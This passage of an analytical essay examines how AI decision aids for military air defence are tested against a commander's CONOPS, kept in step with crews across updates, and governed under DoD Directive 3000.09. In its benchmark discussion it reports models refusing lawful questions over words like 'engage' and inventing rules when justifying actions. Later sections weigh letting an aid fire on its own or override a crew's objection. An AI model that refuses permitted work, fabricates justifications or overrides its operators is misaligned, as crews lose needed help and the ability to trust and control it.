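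Johnson and colleagues' scoring favoured association for verifying the rules of engagement. This method searches large datasets for if-then relationships and produces results that people can read. But rules learned from records of past engagements would describe what crews did, including any bad habits, rather than what their orders required. Since the rules of engagement already exist in writing, it makes more sense to encode them directly and save learning for jobs such as recognising a missile from its radar track.

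Safety engineers also have less experience with learned policies. Berzins (2021) wrote in *Weapons Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* that existing software safety standards assumed people had programmed the system explicitly. The paper's open questions include how to check that training data cover the events that matter and how to detect faults in the criteria a system learns to optimise.

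### A language model with the document

A language model can take the CONOPS in the same wording that officers use. Software adds the text and the current tracks to the model's instructions, the model generates a recommendation, and a second model may check it against the policy. Nobody has to specify how the policy's conditions are grouped. But the disputed cases remain unresolved, and the model's recommendation in such a case will depend on one reading of the policy, possibly a different one each time.

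If the document is long, a retrieval step may select which parts the model gets. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), which reports the ten-command test at a guarded site, describes a system that retrieves only the three policies that best match the user's command. The system scores the match largely on wording. Part of the score is Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

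If the command is "missile inbound airfield", the policy "defend airfield first" shares one of the five distinct words in the two phrases, so its similarity is 0.2. The policy "troop ship gives port priority" shares no words with the command and scores 0, even though it may be the policy that changes the answer. If the CONOPS is only a few pages long, giving the model all of it is safer.

The second model is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Solanki and colleagues use the same underlying model for both jobs, with different instructions, so the second is likely to miss what the first one misses. If it also receives the same three policies, it cannot detect that a fourth was missing.

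Larger tests have measured how well models comply with the laws of war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied most often, in 92% of the cases where a legal limit applied. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31%.

The models that complied more often also identified more of the applicable limits. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to notice a limit, not from deliberately breaking it. This is plausible, but stronger models tend to be better at both tasks, so the correlation doesn't prove that noticing more limits improves compliance. Still, designers could easily make an aid list the applicable policies before it recommends anything. Li and colleagues also report that explicit reasoning helped models avoid inadvertent violations.

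Speed is a problem for small models on local hardware. Llama-3.2-3B took about 27 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, too long for the cruise missile that arrives in 100 seconds. Compressing the model by storing its numbers less precisely cut the time to 17 seconds but reduced its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. Gemma-2B, the most reliable model in the test by Solanki and colleagues, needed only about four seconds, but its commands were much simpler. Testers should therefore use the exact version of the aid and the hardware that the crew will have.

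Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested knowledge of doctrine more directly. They used language models to draft 519 multiple-choice questions from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, then checked the questions by hand and gave them to 21 models. The best two scored 95.4%. Some models invented rules when the researchers asked them to justify an action.

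The models in *ARMOR 2025* answered without access to the texts. A high score is therefore evidence that a model has learned general doctrine, not that it would follow a particular commander's CONOPS. The ten best models also scored within about two percentage points of each other, which could mean that a few of the questions are faulty.

Some researchers measure compliance by counting refusals instead. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Mavi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would refuse unlawful targeting orders. Counting refusals is useful when the orders are unlawful, but a high overall refusal rate doesn't indicate good judgement. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude had the higher compliance rate. In *ARMOR 2025*, some models refused lawful questions, apparently because of words such as "engage".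 An aid that did this would leave its crew without a recommendation when they needed one.

None of the three tests measured how well current models perform when given a CONOPS. Li and colleagues tested general law, Johns and colleagues withheld the text, and Solanki and colleagues used small models and ten commands. Newer models have already replaced those used in all three tests and might do much better with a CONOPS, but an air-defence unit would have to run its own test to find out.

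### Testing whether the aid conforms

Conformance testing works the same way for all five methods. Testers give the aid a situation, record its recommendation and compare it with the answer the CONOPS requires.

People who didn't program the aid should write the test cases, and the people who wrote the CONOPS should approve the answers. If the programmers did these jobs themselves, one misreading of the CONOPS could end up in both the software and the answer key, and the aid would pass. The testers should also keep some cases secret, so that nobody can adjust the aid to fit them.

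Several officers should answer the cases separately before the aid is tested. Johns and colleagues had reviewers independently check a sample of their questions, and removed the ones the reviewers disagreed on. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it would be a mistake for a CONOPS, because its author most needs to see the disputed cases.

Some cases have several acceptable answers, especially when the aid writes whole plans. To handle this in *WARBENCH*, Li and colleagues had three experts in military law turn legal principles into checklists. Three language models then applied the checklists and decided legal questions by majority vote. An air-defence staff could write similar checklists for its CONOPS, but it should use judges other than the models it is testing. All three judges in *WARBENCH* were among the nine models under test, so they may have scored their own answers too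 highly.

Borderline test cases should include values just below, exactly at and just above each threshold. The earlier rule for imminent attacks requires a predicted impact within 2 km of a site and less than 90 seconds away. Testers could combine distances of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 km with times of 89, 90 and 91 seconds. The aid should recommend firing in two of these nine cases. If a programmer has typed "90 seconds or less", it will recommend firing in four, and only the cases at exactly 90 seconds will reveal the error.

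To cover rare cases, testers can try every combination if there are only a few facts, as with the airfield and the port. With more facts, they can at least test every pair of values together. For the 360 combinations of threat, site, ammunition and identification mentioned earlier, 30 well-chosen cases can include every pair. Those cases won't reliably expose a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together.

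Past accidents are another good source of test cases. Testers could include a climbing airliner that someone reports as descending, or a friendly jet whose IFF has failed. Simulators can add situations with many simultaneous events. Calfee (2003) built the simulator described in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* partly to help staffs formulate doctrine. It logs every event, so instructors can trace a mistake to its origin.

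### What counts as a pass

A single percentage is hard to defend as a pass mark, because an aid could score 95% and still break one rule every time it applied, if that rule applied in no more than 5% of the cases. For absolute limits, such as the one on civil air corridors, no failures are defensible. For priorities, the author might review each difference and accept a few where two options score almost the same.

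Even zero failures can be weak evidence of a low failure rate. If an aid passes all of *n* randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 cases, that limit is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no failures.

Language models also need repeated test runs, because they can give different answers to the same question. A model that breaks a rule 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without breaking it. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 runs with no failures.

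These figures apply only if the test cases resemble those the aid will meet, and war changes the mix of cases. Berzins criticises risk analysis for assuming that the chance of an unwanted event stays constant, even though hostile action is far more likely during a conflict. Suppose an aid handles 99.9% of routine tracks correctly but only 80% of complex raids. If raids make up 1% of cases, it gets 99.7% of all cases right. If they make up half, the same aid gets about 90% right.

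Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that the aid will behave well in situations they didn't cover. Sanders cites a 1985 warning by the computer scientist David Parnas, made during the debate over President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas warned that developers couldn't test battle-management software under realistic conditions, and wouldn't know how weapons, sensors and battle managers would be arranged until the moment of battle. Simulation has improved enormously since then, but developers still can't simulate tactics that the enemy hasn't revealed.

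How far a test result extends beyond the tested cases depends on how the policies are programmed. Engineers can read the code for if-then rules and confirm that it treats a missile 40 seconds away the same as one 50 seconds away. They usually can't do this with a learned policy or a language model, so they need to test more cases and set narrower limits on where the crew may rely on the aid. The team will also need to repeat the test after every update.

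### Integrators and signatures

Cruz and colleagues propose that programmers put the matching policies into the aid. But programmers rarely know why a commander values an airfield, and few commanders know what the software can represent. *Integrators at War* (2025), by Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, is about the integrators who work between the two groups.

Müller and colleagues write about AI that advises governments on going to war. Such advice is hard to test because nobody can find out what would have happened after a different decision. Air defence advice is easier to test, since testers can run thousands of engagements and compare each answer with the CONOPS. The integrator's position is much the same in both fields, though. Integrators must understand two groups who may know little about each other's work, and people tend to overlook integrators when they do their job well. When something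 goes wrong, people usually blame the design or the user.

An integrator should join while the authors are still writing the CONOPS. For the airfield sentence, the integrator would draw up the eight cases, take the disputed ones to the author, and ask who will tell the aid about an evacuation. The integrator also has to choose how people will enter policies. Müller and colleagues cite US military planning tools from 2003, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer options. Such users would probably like a single ranked list of sites, but that list could not account for the troop ship.

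A contractor may hesitate to tell a senior officer that an order is ambiguous, and Müller and colleagues warn that users can overrule integrators or even dismiss them. They recommend compulsory training for integrators, organised discussions with users, and minimum standards for what integrators are responsible for. A simple addition would be a written list of questions about the CONOPS, each with the author's answer and name, because a contractor can raise an awkward point more easily when the procedure requires it.

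For missile defence, Sanders wanted the appropriate combatant commander to approve the rules loaded into the system. That is sensible for rules of engagement, but a combatant commander is too senior to decide whether one battery should defend an airfield or a port. The officer who approved the CONOPS should approve how staff translate those local priorities into the system's rules, and a legal adviser should check anything that affects the use of force.

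That officer can't be expected to read code, but can judge the aid's test results and a table of cases and answers, such as the one for the airfield and the port. The officer should sign the table, and an independent tester should sign the results. The integrator should sign a list that matches every line of the CONOPS to its counterpart in the aid. Lines that the aid can't apply should stay on the list, marked as the crew's responsibility, so that nobody assumes the software is handling them.

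## Keeping the crew and the aid on the same version

A shared CONOPS protects the crew only while the crew and the aid use the same edition. Sign-off on a tested aid applies to one edition of the CONOPS and one version of the software, and both will change. If the crew gets a new edition on Monday and the aid gets it the following month, they may disagree in the meantime, even though the writers, programmers and testers all did their jobs properly.

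### Documents, orders and models change at different speeds

Cruz and colleagues recommend updating the CONOPS and the aid's policies at least once a year, and the aid's algorithms and its data on enemy forces and tactics at least once a month. They attribute the yearly interval to Department of Defense standards but don't name one, so the figure is best treated as their advice rather than an American rule. Updating only once a year would be too slow in a war, because air forces usually issue a new air tasking order for every 24 hours of a campaign, and the aid needs the order's data on which friendly aircraft will be flying and where.

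Commercial AI models could soon change nearly as often as the threat data. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), dated 9 January, largely confirms reports that the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. It directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that would make this possible. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for contractors, describes the same aim. Vendors have to make fast deployment possible, and the department will treat this as a main criterion when it buys models. The strategy doesn't order every unit to switch within 30 days, although the department also wrote that it can't work with models that are months old.

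The aim concerns publicly released models such as Grok, which the department planned to put on its classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. It could easily apply to battle management, though it would not cover a program built only to track missiles. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to attacking a target.

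The Department of War also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding. This view is dangerous for an air-defence aid, because test results for an old model are weak evidence about its replacement. The view may be reasonable for software that drafts memos.

| What changes | How often | What can go wrong when only one side has the change |
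|---|---|---|
| CONOPS | At least yearly, on the advice of Cruz and colleagues | The crew and the aid rank the same sites differently |
| Threat data and algorithms | At least monthly, on the same advice | The crew knows about a new missile that the aid can't recognise |
| Campaign orders | Usually daily | The crew expects a returning jet, and the aid treats it as unknown |
| Commercial AI model | Possibly within 30 days of each release | The aid applies the same rules in a new way, and the crew doesn't expect it |

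The last row is easy to overlook because nobody has edited a document. A version of the aid is a combination of model, policies, threat data and current orders. If each of the four is up to date on 95% of days, and they lapse independently, all four are up to date on only 81% of days.

### Switching early or switching together

Suppose the commander changes the CONOPS four times a year. The crew adopts each change after 15 days, because people have to read it and practise. The aid adopts it after 45 days, because programmers have to encode it and testers check the result. The crew and the aid therefore use different versions for 30 days per change, or 120 days a year.

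| When they switch | Days a year both use the old edition | Days they differ | Days both use the new edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew on day 15, aid on day 45 | 60 | 120 | 185 |
| Both on day 45 | 180 | 0 | 185 |
| Crew on day 15, aid on day 20 | 60 | 20 | 285 |
| Both on day 15 | 60 | 0 | 305 |

The share of the year with a mismatch is the gap between the two adoption dates divided by the time between changes, here about a third. If changes came monthly with the same delays, the gap would be as long as the time between changes, so the crew would receive each edition just as the aid received the previous one, and the two would never be on the same edition.

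Making the crew wait until day 45 removes the mismatch but leaves both sides on the old plan for 180 days. The wait is worthwhile if following an outdated plan together does less harm than disagreeing over the new one.

In the earlier example with one interceptor, a crew that uses the new values (6 for the airfield and 4 for the port) saves 4.8 points on average. A crew and an aid that both use the old edition defend the port and save only 3.2. Switching the crew to the new values early is still better if fewer than one in three disagreements last so long that nobody fires in time, since two-thirds of 4.8 is 3.2. If the new values were 5 for the airfield and 4.5 for the port, the limit would be one in ten.

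This calculation assumes that a crew follows the new edition if it decides in time. A crew that usually defers to the aid would end up following the old plan after a delay, so it should wait and switch when the aid does.

For a small adjustment of priorities, the commander should normally switch the crew and the aid to the new plan together. The crew should switch before the aid does if the old plan has become dangerous, for example because airliners have started using a corridor that it treats as closed. The commander can then turn off the aid's recommendations for the affected cases until the aid is updated. The crew loses some help but doesn't have to dispute recommendations based on a plan that everyone knows is out of date.

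Shortening the aid's delay would be better than either choice. Many changes affect only a number, such as the value of the port, and the crew could enter these as settings, much as Aegis crews adjust their doctrine statements. If testers checked the whole permitted range of each setting in advance, an officer could enter the day's orders in minutes, and only changes to the software itself would need the 45 days.

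### How a better model can make a worse team

Crews learn from experience when to check an aid and when to accept its advice. A new model can make that experience misleading, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the old one.

Suppose an aid assesses 800 missiles and 200 drones. The old model gets every missile right but only half the drones, for a total of 900 out of 1,000. The crew has learned to accept its missile assessments and check all its drone assessments. If the crew catches all 100 drone errors, the team makes no mistakes. The new model gets 760 missiles and 190 drones right, for a total of 950. It makes half as many errors, but 40 of its 50 errors concern missiles, which the crew no longer checks, so the team now makes 40 mistakes.

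In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of this problem. The compatibility of an update is the number of cases that both versions get right, divided by the number that the old version got right. If the new model in the example is right about every drone that the old one was right about, the two share 860 correct answers and the compatibility is 860 ÷ 900, or 96%. The score is this high even though all 40 new errors are in cases the crew no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues therefore also defined compatibility with a particular user. An update meets this stricter standard only if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right.

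In a test of the idea, paid online workers sorted boxes into defective and sound ones with help from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so the workers couldn't learn to judge the boxes, but they could learn when Marvin failed, for instance on every blue square. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing.

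Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 boxes and 85% of the time for the next 75. When the update introduced no new errors, the teams' scores improved. When it introduced errors on boxes that Marvin had previously got right, the teams scored lower than they would have with the old version.

The payments help explain why. With the old Marvin, a worker who accepted everything would break even on average, and one who knew exactly when it failed would earn 3.2 cents a box. Knowing exactly when the new Marvin failed would raise that to 3.4 cents. The update could therefore add at most 0.2 cents a box for a worker who already knew Marvin's weaknesses, but it put most of the 3.2 cents at risk by making that knowledge out of date.

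Bansal and colleagues also trained simple models on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000, using data about reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. The replacements performed better in every comparison, but their compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. To fix this, the researchers added a penalty to the training score for errors on cases that the old model had got right. A light penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, and a heavy one reduced accuracy more.

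That work used a game and small models, but later studies found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of models and found that on some tasks more than 60% of answers got worse. The highest figures partly reflect the graded scores used for tasks such as summarising, where even a tiny drop counts as worse. The multiple-choice results are harder to dismiss. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy barely moved, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but about a tenth of the answers went from right to wrong, and about as many must have gone from wrong to right. An extra component trained for compatibility cut the newly wrong answers by about 41% in that update, but increased them by about 8% in an update between two Phi models.

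It would help if software could flag the newly wrong answers as they occur. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs on six pairs of models and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while measures of how much the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Confidence became much less useful when the test also included questions the old model had answered wrongly, and a crew in combat wouldn't know which questions those were.

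Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The models were small and didn't reason at length before answering, so the results may not hold for the largest current ones. The method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, which vendors of closed models don't usually provide. For now, a unit can't count on software to catch the new errors during an engagement and has to look for them before it loads the update.

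### What crews notice

Crews can't be relied on to notice a new model without being told. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using face-recognition software. Each person did eight searches, and the software switched at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model. When asked after each search whether the model had changed, people were right 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. They noticed 57% of real changes, but they also reported a change in 62% of cases where there was none.

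The new model found 76% of the true matches, compared with 54% for the old one. The people using it improved much less, picking out 63% of the matches in their search results, up from 56%, and they were no less likely to choose a wrong face.

Telling users about a new version helps only a little if they don't know what it does differently. In a follow-up study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten experienced users could switch openly between the old and new face-matching models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. They also formed conflicting theories about how the models worked, and some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time to fetch results. A trained crew knows its equipment better than most volunteers do, but under a 100-second deadline it has less time than they do to wonder whether the software has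 changed.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls part of this problem "update opacity", meaning that even experts can't tell why a new version of a model answers the same input differently from the old one. A human adviser who changes their mind can explain why. Users of an updated model may assume that the newest answer is best, or defer to it because they are tired. Hatherley suggests that interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow, may often be the better choice where the stakes are high. This is another reason to keep priorities and limits in readable rules.

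### Moving everyone to a new version

The officer who approves the CONOPS should also be responsible for the combined version, which is the document plus the model, policies and threat data that testers have checked against it. Nobody should be able to change any part without that officer's agreement. Each unit also needs someone on site to confirm that the crew and the aid have both switched to a new version. This could be the responsible AI officer that CSET recommends for military units to pass on new information and report incidents. The Department of War has ordered each service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI integration lead. These leads are too senior to keep track of one battery, but they could set a common system for numbering versions across all batteries.

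The version number should appear on the aid's screen and on the crew's printed cards, so that an officer coming on watch can compare them quickly. The software should also calculate a short code from the policy files and check it against the approved list. Otherwise, someone could edit a policy without changing the version number, and the screen would still show the approved number even though the rules had changed.

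Before loading an update, testers should run the conformance tests on it and then compare the old and new versions case by case. They should list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, sorted by whether crews normally check that kind of recommendation. Computing time is rarely the obstacle, since 3,000 cases take less than a day even at 27 seconds a decision, the speed of a small language model on a gaming laptop. Officers need longer to review the differences, and crews need time to practise. A 30-day target could be realistic if the department saves time by automating the tests rather than skipping them.

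The same list provides most of the change notice. An invented notice might read: "Edition 12 takes effect at 0600 UTC on 3 March. The port is now worth 8 when a troop ship is in, so expect the aid to recommend the port more often. In tests, the new model missed 4 of 100 cruise missiles flying low in rain, while the old one missed none. In rain, check low-flying tracks yourselves." A crew can use this notice without understanding how the model reasons.

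Hatherley discusses similar notices, called update cards, and doubts that developers could keep producing them if a system changed every other day. The cards could also overload the people reading them. Both objections are fair, and the best answer is to update less often. A unit could install routine improvements once a quarter and reserve immediate updates for serious faults and new threats. The crew would sometimes use a model two or three months old, which the Pentagon wants to avoid, but they would know its weaknesses.

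Cruz and colleagues recommend testing updates before installing them and keeping backups. For an aid, the backup should be the whole previous version, ready to load within minutes. Restoring only the old model would pair it with the new policies, a combination testers may not have tried. But restoring everything would leave the aid with the old CONOPS while the crew had the new one. Testers should therefore also approve the old model with the new policies before the update, so that a fault in the new model doesn't force the crew back to the old CONOPS.

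The owner should decide in advance what triggers a return to the old model. A single breach of an absolute limit would be a sensible trigger, but a few odd recommendations might not be, because going back also brings back the old model's mistakes. In the example with missiles and drones, going back would remove the 40 errors the crew doesn't check for, but the crew would have to catch 100 drone errors again.

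An enemy will try to jam communications, so units need a procedure for when they are cut off from the network. The simplest is for the crew and the aid to stay on the last edition they share. If a change reaches the crew by voice radio, an officer can enter it in the aid as a setting, or mark the affected rule as suspended so that the aid stops making recommendations based on it.

Permissions should also expire after a set time without contact, but prohibitions should stay in force until someone with authority lifts them. For example, an aid's authority to fire if nobody answers within 20 seconds might lapse after 48 hours without contact, while a ban on firing into a civil air corridor would remain. The expiry time is hard to choose because the start of an attack may be what cuts off contact. A commander might reasonably let permission to fire on ballistic missiles last longer than permission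 to fire on aircraft.

Two units can also have different editions when each crew has the same edition as its own aid. Suppose edition 11 makes the southern battery responsible for the port and edition 12 gives the job to the northern one. If the northern battery loses contact before it receives edition 12 and the southern battery switches to it, each will leave the port to the other. Headquarters can prevent this by having the southern battery keep the job until the northern one confirms that it has taken over. For a while both may fire at the same missile, which wastes an interceptor but doesn't leave the port undefended.

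## Acting when the crew and the aid still disagree

A crew and an aid using the same edition of the CONOPS can still choose different courses of action. The radar may be faulty, an officer may misread a label, or the crew and the aid may assess an unusual flight path differently. The commander therefore has to decide in advance whose plan to follow if time runs out before anyone knows which is right.

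### Two plans in 180 seconds

Suppose a battery has 180 seconds from identifying a threat to the last useful moment to launch an interceptor. The aid takes 10 seconds to recommend a course of action, and the crew takes another 90 to work out its own. The plans differ, and resolving the conflict takes 60 seconds more. That leaves 20 seconds to give the order and launch.

Now suppose the aid gets a better track at second 120 and replaces its recommendation. The crew has already spent 20 seconds discussing the old one. If they start again, they will finish at second 270, a minute and a half too late. If they spend 20 seconds checking only what has changed and then finish the remaining 40 seconds of discussion, they will decide at second 180, with no time left to launch.

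This could happen in most engagements. An aid that recalculates every 30 seconds after its first recommendation will do so four times before the order has to go out at second 160. If each recalculation has a 20% chance of changing the plan, the plan has a 59% chance of changing at least once.

Cruz and colleagues rated delays like these as the worst failure in their missile-defence scenario, so they wanted a required reaction time. This sets a deadline for discussion, and engineers can work back from it to decide how fast the aid must be. But it doesn't settle which plan to follow. If the aid also recalculated at the deadline, as the students proposed, a new plan would appear at second 160, when nobody would have time to check it.

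It would be better to freeze the recommendation once the crew starts comparing plans. The aid would keep recalculating in the background but interrupt only if the old plan had become impossible or forbidden, or the new one were much better. If checking a change takes 20 seconds, even a much better plan is no use if it arrives after second 140.

The crew could also look for the conflict earlier, since in this timeline they don't discover it until second 100.

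| Seconds | Original timeline | Revised timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | The aid recommends a plan at second 10, and the crew starts its own assessment | The crew records a quick first choice while the aid keeps its plan hidden |
| 30–100 | The crew continues its assessment | The screen displays both plans and the main fact or rule that separates them, and the crew checks it |
| 100–140 | The crew discusses the conflict | The crew asks a second officer, if they still disagree with the aid |
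| 140–160 | The crew is still discussing the conflict | The crew applies the commander's fallback rule |
| 160–180 | Order and launch | Order and launch |

The aid hides its plan for 20 seconds so that the crew makes its first choice independently. Otherwise, the crew might adopt the aid's plan without noticing, and agreement would be little evidence that the plan is sound. But quick choices are worse than careful ones, so the crew will sometimes investigate a conflict that a longer assessment would have avoided.

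### Whose plan goes ahead

A commander has four main options for the fallback rule.

| Fallback rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The crew prevails | Someone present is responsible, and may know things the sensors can't detect | A tired or frightened crew can overrule a correct aid |
| The aid prevails after a deadline | There is always a decision in time | The crew may be silent because they are still checking, or because their screen has failed |
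| A safe default applies | The commander can choose it calmly beforehand | No single action is safe against every threat |
| A second person decides | A fresh view may expose a mistake | It takes time, and the second person may be looking at the same faulty data |

Whether the crew or the aid should prevail depends on the kind of threat, and overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded engagements, the aid was right 950 times and the crew 900 times. Both were right in 880, the aid alone in 70, and the crew alone in 20. In the missile engagements, the aid alone was right 68 times and the crew alone 5 times. In the aircraft engagements, the aid alone was right twice and the crew alone 15 times. If the aid prevails over missiles and the crew over aircraft, they will get 83 of the 90 cases where only one was right, compared with 70 if the aid always prevails and 20 if the crew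 always does.

Discussion can also delay a decision until it is too late. Suppose the aid is right in 70% of disagreements over a certain kind of missile, and a full discussion raises the share of correct decisions to 85%. Discussion is then better than following the aid immediately only if fewer than about 18% of discussions run past the deadline (1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.85). A commander who knows from exercises that a third run late should shorten the discussion or skip it.

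Letting the aid prevail after a deadline can mean that it acts when nobody has answered or that it acts even though the crew has said no. The first is defensible when a missile is about to hit the base, but the second is much harder to defend because the crew may have just learned that the "missile" is a returning jet. The crew therefore needs a way to object in a second, without having to propose a better plan.

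Whether firing or holding fire is the safer default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If shots always hit, firing does less expected harm when the probability of an attack is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from shooting down something harmless and *M* is the harm from letting an attack through. If the contact could be an airliner and the commander considers shooting one down nine times as bad as taking a hit, the threshold is 90%, so holding fire is the safe default when the aircraft's identity is in doubt. For an object on a ballistic path, a mistaken shot might waste only an interceptor. If that is a twentieth as bad as a hit, the threshold is about 5%, and firing is the safe default.

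A second person helps most when they have different information, such as another ship's radar picture or the day's flight schedule. The crew should also be required to ask for that person's judgement. In 1988, the commander of the frigate Sides judged the airliner correctly but never sent that judgement to Vincennes.

For most batteries, a mixture makes sense. The crew consults a second person if there is time, and after that the default depends on the threat. If a ballistic missile is heading for the base, the aid fires unless someone objects, but if the threat is an aircraft, the battery fires only when ordered to.

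### What Directive 3000.09 permits

American commanders can't choose freely among these rules. The main policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year, which according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In July, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described the update as pending. No revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is the latest one that outsiders can check. Any limits copied from the directive into a CONOPS would need to be checked again each year.

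Under the 2023 text, designers must build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. A commander who approves a fallback rule in advance, knowing what the aid can and can't do, could therefore be exercising some of the required judgment.

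The permitted fallback rules depend on how the directive classifies the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find them, rank them and time the shot. An air-defence system stays in this class if the crew's decision always overrides the aid's. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. A system that fires when the crew does not respond is autonomous even if the crew can stop it, though the directive then calls it "operator-supervised".

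The U.S. Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems used for local defence of staffed installations, or of ships and vehicles with people aboard, against time-critical attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers. The targets must be equipment, such as missiles. The exemption probably covers a battery that lets its aid fire, unless the crew objects, at missiles heading for its own base. A system defending a whole region might not count as local defence.

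An aid that can override a crew's objection almost certainly loses the exemption, because operators of a supervised system must be able to intervene and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The services could still seek senior approval for such a weapon. If the military need is urgent, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The Congressional Research Service notes that a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

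The directive also gives some support to a safe default. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operators intended, it must either end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. Stopping isn't always right, though. The directive's definition of failure rules out minimising risk by never engaging targets.

A battery commander cannot turn an aid that only advises into one that fires when the crew doesn't respond just by adding a line to the CONOPS. Combatant commanders have to use each weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Changing what the aid does when the crew doesn't respond could move the weapon from one class to the other, so CONOPS writers need to know which class their equipment is approved for.

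The display must also match the rule. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, for example by clearly indicating which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The display in the fictional destroyer scene would not meet that requirement, because it read "Engage Target?" while the laser was preparing to fire without an answer. To comply, it could have read "Firing in 12 seconds unless you stop it."

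The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a planning tool on a separate computer could fall outside it even if a crew fired on its advice every time. *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. That change would be sensible for battle management aids, because a crew with 20 seconds to approve a recommendation depends on the software whether or not the software is connected to the launcher.

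Official policy is moving towards more use of AI, with people still responsible. In April, the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June, though this step does not make it law. The bill emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

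### What allied policy adds

Allied policies use similar wording and leave as much undefined. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the UK's Joint Service Publication 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", and a related British policy document refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility.

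None of these phrases specifies how many seconds a crew must have or whose plan prevails. A British commander might reach the same fallback rule as an American one if the amount of human involvement depends on the context, even though "control" sounds stricter than "judgment". The NATO wording has the clearest practical consequence. If an aid fires because nobody answered, somebody must already be responsible for the shot, so the CONOPS should name the officer who authorised the rule and the officer on watch who could have stopped it.

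### How people respond to advice they disagree with

A fallback rule that gives the crew the final decision works only if the crew can tell good advice from bad. People can fail at this because of automation bias (trusting a machine's advice too much) or algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice even when it deserves trust).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look each time.

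After each first answer, a cadet usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

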